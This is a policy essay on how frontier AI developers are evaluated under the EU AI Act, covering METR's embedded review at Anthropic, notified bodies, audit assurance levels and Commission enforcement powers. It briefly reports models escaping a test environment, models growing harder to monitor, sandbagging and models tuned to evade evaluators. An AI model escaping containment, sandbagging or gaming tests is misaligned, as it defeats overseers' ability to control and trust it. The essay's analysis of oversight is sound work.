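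METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The published evidence includes the trend in Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

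METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that important evidence was withheld, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. That is a real loss in this case, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

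The access still revealed something no outsider could have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than double. METR read a confidential version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

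The redaction terms Anthropic announced in October are narrower than the ones for this assessment, which let it redact any non-public information. Using the October terms here might not have changed the result much. Amodei's own proposal, as Charnock and colleagues summarise it, would let a company remove commercially sensitive information, and that description could cover almost anything that would help a competitor.

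### How far the arrangements depend on the company

The narrow scope of OpenAI's agreements has drawn the most criticism. OpenAI gives evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the task. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that this falls short of Altman's promise, which OpenAI did not mention when it announced the agreements. In OpenAI's defense, the company described the agreements as a first phase, and even the GovAI paper would limit evaluators to what their task requires. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo may explain publicly what it could not examine. Readers can then discount the findings where they should, but they still won't know what the unexamined material would have shown. For example, if METR finds nothing wrong in the largest training run, nobody outside the company will know whether the smaller ones had problems.

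Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule could matter more than the redactions. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot report this without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as a log that shows the gap. The rule keeps rumors out of the reports, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But frank talk with staff is one of the main advantages of working on site, and the rule gives OpenAI a say over whether evaluators can publish much of what they learn that way.

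All of this also depends on goodwill, because no company has to host evaluators. The Code requires external evaluators but does not require companies to embed them. Charnock and colleagues note that a company that hosts evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that a less scrupulous competitor avoids. A company may also prefer to invite outsiders when it expects favourable findings. Charnock and colleagues propose fixed terms, regular reports and, for the most serious unresolved concerns, a report to a government body. This last step would matter most if a company refused to act, but they admit that it may be hard to arrange while the system is voluntary.

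Good access would not make up for weak methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Qualified assessors are also scarce, as Microsoft complained in 2025. The shortage is a bigger problem for embedded evaluation, which can occupy a whole team for months, and METR is already committed at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

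### What the AI Office is asking

The AI Office has taken up the idea but has not yet said whether it expects providers to adopt it. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited experts to submit proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. It defines embedded evaluation much as GovAI does, as an extended assessment of systemic risks by qualified outsiders with employee-like access to models, systems, staff and documents.

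The AI Office asks what qualifications embedded evaluators need beyond the criteria for other external evaluators, how to take account of a track record that is mostly confidential, and whether a regulator should grade them. It also asks which internal models, logs and incident records they should see, for how long, and how to settle disputes when an evaluator wants to widen the scope. Other questions are on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state what is missing and how much that affects the conclusions. METR's experience at Anthropic is directly relevant to that question. The workshop may also discuss which risks embedded evaluators are suited to assessing, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a waiting period before changing jobs.

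The answers could affect even companies that have made no pledges. Evaluations under Article 55 must reflect the state of the art, and the AI Office describes the workshop as an exchange on the state of the art in embedded evaluation. If the office decides that the state of the art includes embedding for some risks, a provider that relied only on API tests would have to explain why those were enough.

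## The case for accredited auditors working to standards

Each company that hosts embedded evaluators has negotiated its own terms with them, and the AI Office is still asking what the evaluators should examine. Supporters of accredited auditing would rather check AI the way Europe checks medical devices and lifts. For those products, an authority first confirms that an outside organisation is competent. The organisation then compares the product with written requirements and inspects how the company designs, tests and monitors it, and the company cannot sell the product if it fails.

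Many of the people who favor accredited auditors already work in product safety. *EU AI Act Notified Bodies*, a guide from the testing company Nemko, likens assessment under the Act to the established checks on medical devices and industrial products. Nemko sells such assessments, so it would profit from them. CEN and CENELEC, the organisations that write most European standards, see their work as the basis for compliance. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, backed the first AI Act standard because it turns legal requirements into processes that someone can verify, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

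*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for extending auditing to the developers of the most capable models. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, though the paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act already uses this approach for some high-risk systems. The rules on who assesses what are in the European Commission's *Article 43*, which the Omnibus has since amended for regulated products:

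| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment or exam scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI requirements added |

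A company that sells recruitment software therefore does not have to show it to an outside assessor before sale. The company follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation for the product's compliance, and checks its design and development process. The Commission can move such uses to outside assessment, but it must consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

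In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added an assessment of the company's quality management system for regulated products. They also confirmed that adding AI to a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own law lets manufacturers skip outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they have also applied standards or equivalent Commission specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the system. These rules no longer cover machinery. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

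The Act treats complete standards partly as a substitute for outside assessors. A biometrics company needs a notified body while the standards are missing, but can assess itself once it has applied them in full. People who want both written standards and independent auditors therefore get less from the Act than the term "conformity assessment" suggests.

### How a notified body examines a system

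The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what a notified body does. The provider applies to a body of its choice and declares that it has not made the same application elsewhere. The body first assesses the quality management system, meaning the company's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI systems. It then examines the technical documentation for the particular system, and can ask for more in stages:

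1. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. This can be remote access.
2. It can require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests.
3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
4. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including the relevant parameters. It must first have exhausted all other reasonable means of checking compliance, and it must give reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

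Suppose a company wants a certificate for a system that infers callers' emotions from their voices. The documentation reports 90 percent accuracy, but the test data contain few older callers. The notified body asks for a test on more recordings from older people. The company runs that test on clean studio recordings, so the body runs its own on ordinary telephone calls, and accuracy falls to 60 percent. If that result breaches the Act's requirements, the body can refuse the certificate without seeing the model's parameters. It would need them only if all these tests failed to show whether the system complies.

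An assessor who relies on the company's data can easily repeat the company's mistakes. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, therefore expects its members to need independent, well-documented datasets for some additional tests, as well as access to manufacturers' data (*European Artificial Intelligence Act*, position paper, 2025).

Getting access to the parameters is harder when a company has built its system on someone else's model, because it may use the model through an API and have no parameters to hand over. The Act requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier will provide, and the Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The agreement must allow the system's provider to comply with the Act, but that could still leave room for argument about what a notified body may inspect.

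If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, with conditions if necessary. If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. The body also periodically audits the provider's quality management system, with access to the premises where the provider develops and tests its AI, and can run more tests on certified systems. These powers come with the provider's application, so the body, unlike METR at Anthropic, does not need an invitation to investigate further.

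### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad, so a company and its assessor can disagree about what they mean. A harmonised standard reduces this uncertainty by giving the company a detailed specification to follow. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the European Commission then reviews whether it accurately reflects the law. According to the Commission, following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with the Act only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

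EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first AI Act standard that the Commission has referenced. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the Commission's reference to 14 October. The standard covers how a company manages its work, so a regulator would not have to presume that a particular system is accurate or secure just because its maker follows the standard.

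The standards for other requirements are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May, the stage at which national standards bodies and others comment on a draft. The cybersecurity standard reached enquiry the same month, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as its forecast publication date. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the forecast date for the logging standard. If the Commission takes about three months to review that standard, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have about three months left before the first high-risk requirements apply in December 2027.

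A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 under development. These figures overstate progress, because the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have adopted an exceptional measure under which a draft standard can skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result at enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry are then not addressed until the next version of the standard. An auditor may therefore spend the first years checking companies against a standard with known, uncorrected faults.

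Who writes the standards is also disputed. The European Ombudsman has examined a complaint about AI standard-setting. The complainant had asked the Commission about transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the committee. ANEC, a consumer organisation, says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Its participation is reassuring, but it does not show whether the committee as a whole is balanced.

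### Who checks the assessors

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act. Nemko warned of a shortage before the designation rules took effect in August 2025. The Omnibus lets notified bodies under existing product laws assess AI in those products if authorities have already checked that the bodies meet certain requirements of the Act. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act itself within 18 months, by late January 2028.

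Each designation covers particular types of AI. A new list of codes separates, for example, systems that process images from generative systems, including those built on general-purpose models, and puts agentic AI under a code for emerging technologies. If the authorities test expertise properly, this should stop a body from assessing an AI agent based on its experience with medical scanners.

Accreditation is a separate check on competence, and it has its own international norms. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a CEN-CENELEC report on AI conformity assessment, lists six of them:

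| Norm | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that validate or verify claims |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | The accreditation bodies that check all the others |

A laboratory that runs hacking tests on a model would use ISO/IEC 17025, while ISO/IEC 17029 better fits a firm that checks whether a developer's safety claims are true. Both standards cover matters such as competence, impartiality and records. They do not specify which hacking tasks make a good test, so an accredited laboratory could follow the standard and still run a poor test.

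### What changes when the provider also built the model

The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for any required outside assessment of a high-risk system whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust the work to a designated notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the job immediately if the body does it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly. The same procedure applies to high-risk systems that need outside assessment and are built into very large online platforms or search engines.

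This covers very little for companies that build on their own models. The provision excludes AI in regulated products, and biometrics is the only listed use for which the Act can require a notified body. A model developer might go through the procedure if it built an emotion-recognition system on its own model, but the notified body would check only that system, not whether the developer met its duties under Article 55.

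### Auditing the developers of the most capable models

Brundage and colleagues propose filling this gap with private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. These auditors would examine developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. The proposal focuses on models whose weights are not public, and covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law, and industry best practice.

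The paper argues that the auditor should judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading about the rest of the company. A developer might have a well-protected public chatbot and an internal agent with far wider permissions. Its API might be secure while attackers could steal the weights from a poorly guarded training cluster. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may behave differently once engineers connect it to tools. The auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models and systems.

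How much they could conclude would depend on which of four AI Assurance Levels the audit followed. The costs are the authors' own loose estimates, and the conclusions are based on their examples:

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | In three weeks of tests, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyber-attacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
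| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | We reproduced the company's capability tests, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training run above the agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
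| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in cryptography |

At level 1, auditors test several versions of the model through an API. They can switch off some safety filters and see a limited set of internal documents. Level 2 adds grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and interviews with staff from different departments. Level 3 gives auditors white-box access and authority to look into anything that worries them. Level 4 adds several independent teams, unannounced inspections and technical checks on the hardware.

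Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all such developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought level 2 was achievable by mid-2026 with some investment, and that levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 at the earliest. An external evaluation under the Code that lasts 20 business days and uses only an API would be at about level 1. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic was closer to level 2 in length and access, but it covered only a small part of what a level 2 audit would cover.

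Under the EU's product-safety system, a notified body has legal powers but no mandate to assess a general-purpose model. The auditors in this proposal would cover the whole developer, but they would have no legal right of entry and, for now, no accreditation scheme of their own. They would also need something definite to audit against. According to the paper, auditing requires meaningful safety and security standards, with strong incentives to follow them. EN 18286 was written for providers of AI systems, so in Europe an auditor of models would have to rely mainly on the Code and the company's own safety framework.

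### Can standards and audits keep up with the models?

Outside assessment can go ahead before standards are ready, because a notified body can compare a system directly with the Act. For biometrics, the Act requires this when there is no standard. But two bodies may then read the same requirement differently, and a company can apply to whichever it expects to be more lenient. Late standards are a bigger problem for the most capable models, because by the time a committee agrees on a test, the newest models may pass it easily or have abilities it does not cover.

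Models also change faster than the usual audit cycle. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether to extend the certificate or require a new assessment. A substantial modification needs a new assessment, except in systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider described the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. This process works well for a scanner that gets new software once a year. A company that replaces the model behind its product every month could spend much of its time reporting changes, or be tempted to call most of them minor.

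Supporters reply that this is why auditors should examine processes as well as products. A company's rules for deciding on a release may stay the same through ten models, so an auditor can check them thoroughly once or twice a year. Brundage and colleagues would add a review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that change daily, such as an API's behavior. A finding would lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer held. This approach is sensible, but it depends on monitoring that can distinguish important changes from trivial ones. A company can also follow a good process and still release a dangerous model, so auditing the process reduces the need for repeated tests but doesn't remove it.

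### Paperwork and payment

Critics of auditing worry that it rewards companies for good paperwork. Annex VII is open to this objection, because a notified body can issue a certificate without running the system if it finds the documentation convincing. Level 1 of the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal has a similar weakness, since auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. The paper acknowledges that some professions would not call such work an audit.

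They would let auditors choose their own measures and have them compare documents with practice. At level 2, for example, an auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, read the records of a release decision and then ask the people involved about it. If the company withheld information without good reason, the auditor would count that against it. They also want an oversight body with the power to revoke auditors' accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. These measures would make it harder to get away with a superficial audit, but most of them do not yet exist for AI.

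Payment is the harder problem to solve. A provider chooses and pays its notified body, and a body that refuses too many certificates may lose customers. The ban on parallel applications stops a provider from trying several bodies at once, but the provider can still pick the one with a reputation for leniency. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They would require payment from someone other than the audited company only at level 3 and above. At level 2, their goal for the leading developers, the company could still pay its auditors, but the auditors would have to draw their income from a range of sources.

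The Omnibus procedure for systems built on a provider's own model is already law and partly addresses this problem. The provider still pays the notified body, but the Commission assigns the work and the body can lose it for poor performance, so it has less reason to please the provider. No such arrangement exists for the models themselves. The nearest equivalent is the Commission's power to appoint independent experts.

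## The case for testing by the public authority

METR can work inside Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it, and a notified body examines only the systems that providers submit to it. Supporters of public testing argue that only a public body with legal powers can make an unwilling company hand over its records and its model. For general-purpose models in the EU, that body is the European Commission, acting through the AI Office.

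In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, responded to the Commission's draft rules for its own evaluations. Its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), welcomed the broad access to models that the draft gave the Commission and asked for several rules to be tougher. In November three other non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter argues that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should be able to verify those claims. The signatories want the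 Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

Russell had also signed the September letter on embedded evaluators. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator could rely on embedded evaluators at companies that cooperate and use its legal powers only on those that don't.

### From questions to fines

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if at least a third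 of the panel's members agree, but the AI Office may refuse. Citing the Commission's guidelines, Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that have not signed the Code of Practice should expect more of these requests.

The rules for testing the model itself are in the European Commission's *Article 92*. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its approval. It can then evaluate a model for either of two reasons:

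- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the answers to an Article 91 request are insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk category, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel.

The AI Office must request information before it tests a model for compliance, but it can test for a suspected systemic risk without doing so. The words "in particular" suggest that it also need not wait for an alert from the panel, which can adopt one by simple majority.

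Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission tell a provider to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative. The Commission can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict the model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. If the provider offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and take no further action.

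This makes evaluation more important than its place in the sequence suggests. Article 93 gives the Commission no general power to order compliance with Article 55, which contains the duties on testing and systemic risk. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can order the company to add a safeguard, for example. Without an evaluation, it must negotiate, fine the company for the breach, or use the much blunter power to take the model off the market.

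The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaking the rules, failing to answer a request, ignoring a corrective measure or refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the article contains no such distinction. He estimates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for a company like Google's parent, Alphabet. The Commission must show intent or negligence, send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

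A hypothetical case shows how the powers fit together. A company reports that its new model cannot break into a well-defended network. The AI Office asks for the test records and receives a two-page summary. It consults the Board and demands access to the model. The Office's experts give the model better tools than the company did, and the model breaks in on 18 of 50 attempts. The Commission now has grounds to require stronger safeguards. The company could offer to restrict the model's hacking abilities to approved customers, and the Commission could make that promise binding. If the company had refused access, the Commission could have fined it, but without a test result the Commission would have had no basis for ordering specific safeguards.

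Uuk thought one-off fines might not make a company comply quickly. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow until the company complied, but does not specify when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. A company that valued its secrets highly enough might therefore pay the fine and still refuse access. The threat of losing the EU market is probably a stronger incentive than a fine.

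### What the Commission can demand to see

The Act mentions access only through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, is far more specific. It entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission demands access by formal decision. The decision must specify the technical means, the tools and components, and the conditions, including the deadline. It can also set minimum requirements for the speed of the model's responses and the volume of requests it can handle. These requirements matter because testing an AI agent can take thousands of long runs, and a company could spoil the test just by providing a slow connection.

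The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Depending on that purpose, the Commission can ask for:

- an API or internal access;
- the source code;
- the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running, which could mean pausing an agent halfway through a task and reading its memory;
- every level of access that the company's own employees have.

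The provider must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. A provider that blocked the testers' account after a few suspicious requests would probably break this rule, since cyber and biological tests consist largely of such requests.

Uuk welcomed the list because it should prevent long court battles over what the Commission may see. He cited METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, now an old model, in which METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging". He also asked the Commission to state explicitly that its testers could have a version of the model without safeguards, and enough time given the model's complexity. Neither is in the final Article 2. The Commission could still demand a version without safeguards, because the provider must give access to every element of the model that the evaluation needs. The Commission also decides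 case by case how long an evaluation lasts.

Even with these powers, the Commission may not be able to see everything that embedded evaluators see. Article 2 covers access to a model, and neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviews with staff. The Commission can ask for documents about how a company monitors its internal agents, but it is less clear that the Commission could attack the monitoring system to look for flaws, as METR's employee did at Anthropic.

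The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging what the Commission's testers do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Uuk supported this power because a company that could watch the tests might adapt the model to them, for example by training it to refuse the testers' exact requests without making it any safer against slightly different ones. But companies also use logs to detect theft, so switching them all off while outsiders handle the weights would be reckless. Because the Commission can require only what is necessary, the provider can keep security logs that do not reveal the tests.

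Without logs, a company that disputes a result may have no record of its own to compare with the Commission's account. It can ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents those findings mention, with confidential information removed, while a small number of outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see more. The company has at least 21 days to respond in writing.

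### Acting before an investigation is complete

An evaluation may take months, and a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in that time. Article 5 of the regulation therefore allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without evaluating the model first. The Commission must have urgent grounds, such as a risk of serious damage to health or safety, and a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the Act, which means that the evidence available before a full investigation points to a breach.

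The Commission can take interim measures only before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. Uuk called this limit arbitrary when it appeared in the draft, but the final text kept it. If an urgent danger is discovered after proceedings open, the Commission has to use its ordinary power to restrict or withdraw the model. Uuk also wanted confirmation that interim measures could apply to models already on sale. The final text does not include this confirmation, but its wording is broad enough to cover those models.

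A company might also challenge interim measures in court because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention them. The power to impose them comes from a Commission regulation, whose stated legal basis is the Commission's authority to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office reserves its formal powers for cases where informal talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and that the office has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

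Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. On external evaluation, Virkkunen explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to outsiders and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The answers should give the AI Office its first systematic view of how companies apply the Code's rules on external evaluators.

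The safety inquiry was smaller than the number of companies contacted suggests. On 1 September the Commission said that it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). But Euractiv had reported that these requests were about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions, because the AI Office was already in close contact with others.

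The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became more pointed in the autumn. By 9 October it had demanded information from both companies after the summer's break-ins, according to the German news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin relays a Euronews report, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission requested further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

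Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open probes that month. The press and Commission accounts of enforcement up to that date describe requests and replies, but no Article 92 evaluation. One could be under way, since Article 92 does not require the AI Office to announce it. But the public record shows no use so far of the access powers in the July regulation, so it is not yet known how well they work against a company that resists.

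An earlier incident supports the signatories' complaint about self-declaration. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. A regulator that learns about incidents mainly from the companies will sometimes not know it has reason to investigate.

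### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Shortly before its new powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that just over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Christoph considered the office significantly under-resourced. He cited a report in which Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

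A rough calculation suggests that the worry is justified. METR and Apollo each have a team of six at a single company. Similar teams at the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters had in mind would need 30 to 90 people. The safety unit could not staff those teams and still read Model Reports, follow up incidents and hold compliance talks. It could manage one or two thorough evaluations at a time, which may be enough if the power to evaluate works mainly as a threat, but would not be enough for routine public testing of every leading model.

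The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. It has recruited 60 people to the panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. But many of the best-qualified people already work with the companies. One panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, heads Apollo, and the Commission would have to consider Apollo's agreement with OpenAI before appointing him to test an OpenAI model. Embedded evaluation and public testing therefore compete for some of the same specialists.

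The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act gives some idea of the likely pace of enforcement. That law's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against several others. It imposed no fines in those cases during the first year, even with more staff and long experience of competition cases. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

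### What the public would learn

The public could learn less from an evaluation by the public authority than from a private one, even if the authority's was more thorough. Uuk objected that the draft regulation had no rules on publishing evaluation results and that its confidentiality rules mainly protected providers. He proposed publishing summaries with trade secrets removed and giving civil society groups and researchers a formal way to submit evidence. The artificialintelligenceact.eu outline of the final regulation lists confidentiality and access to the file among its subjects, but not publication.

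METR, by comparison, published its main conclusions about Anthropic despite heavy redactions. If the AI Office tested the same model, read everything and accepted the company's explanations, outsiders might never hear about it, and so could not tell whether the office had found nothing wrong or had missed something.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a company has a stronger case for withholding its weights if the regulator cannot keep them safe. Appointed experts must therefore protect what they see, and the Commission has to assess their security arrangements before it appoints them. The need for security justifies keeping weights and dangerous test material confidential, but not concealing that an evaluation took place, which risks it covered or what the Commission concluded.

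### Models that are still being tested

Lawyers have raised the more fundamental objection that the Commission may have no power over the models that caused the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly" does not cover that stage (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He thought it a stretch to claim that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less certain. He told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act works like product law and its main concepts concern placing products on the market.

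The Commission has given two different answers. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. But an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

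On the broader view, the AI Office could examine an unreleased model before anything went wrong, but on the official's view it would have to wait for a model to escape and could not examine most of the models that companies use only internally. Public testing would then come too late for some of the worst risks, which is the weakness Apollo sees in tests just before release.

The text of the Act partly supports each side. Some duties clearly begin before release, since Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise during development, and a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission also counts certain internal uses as placing a model on the market. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research and development, which would be odd if lawmakers had wanted the AI Office to supervise ordinary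 testing. The comparison with a virus is a better argument that the Commission should have this power than that the Act grants it.

The AI Office can avoid part of the dispute by examining what a company promised. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies keep its commitments, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. Both companies have models on the EU market, so the Commission can ask how they manage risk without first proving that it may test an unreleased model. But if it demanded the weights of an unreleased model, the company would have a serious legal argument for refusing, and the courts might need years to settle it.

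## How much access an evaluator needs

A company will ask why an evaluator needs its model's weights before handing them over. The Commission must answer that question too, because the access it demands must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Most external evaluators have had much less access. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outsiders rarely, if ever, saw a developer's training data, the internal workings of its model or even basic documentation of its training.

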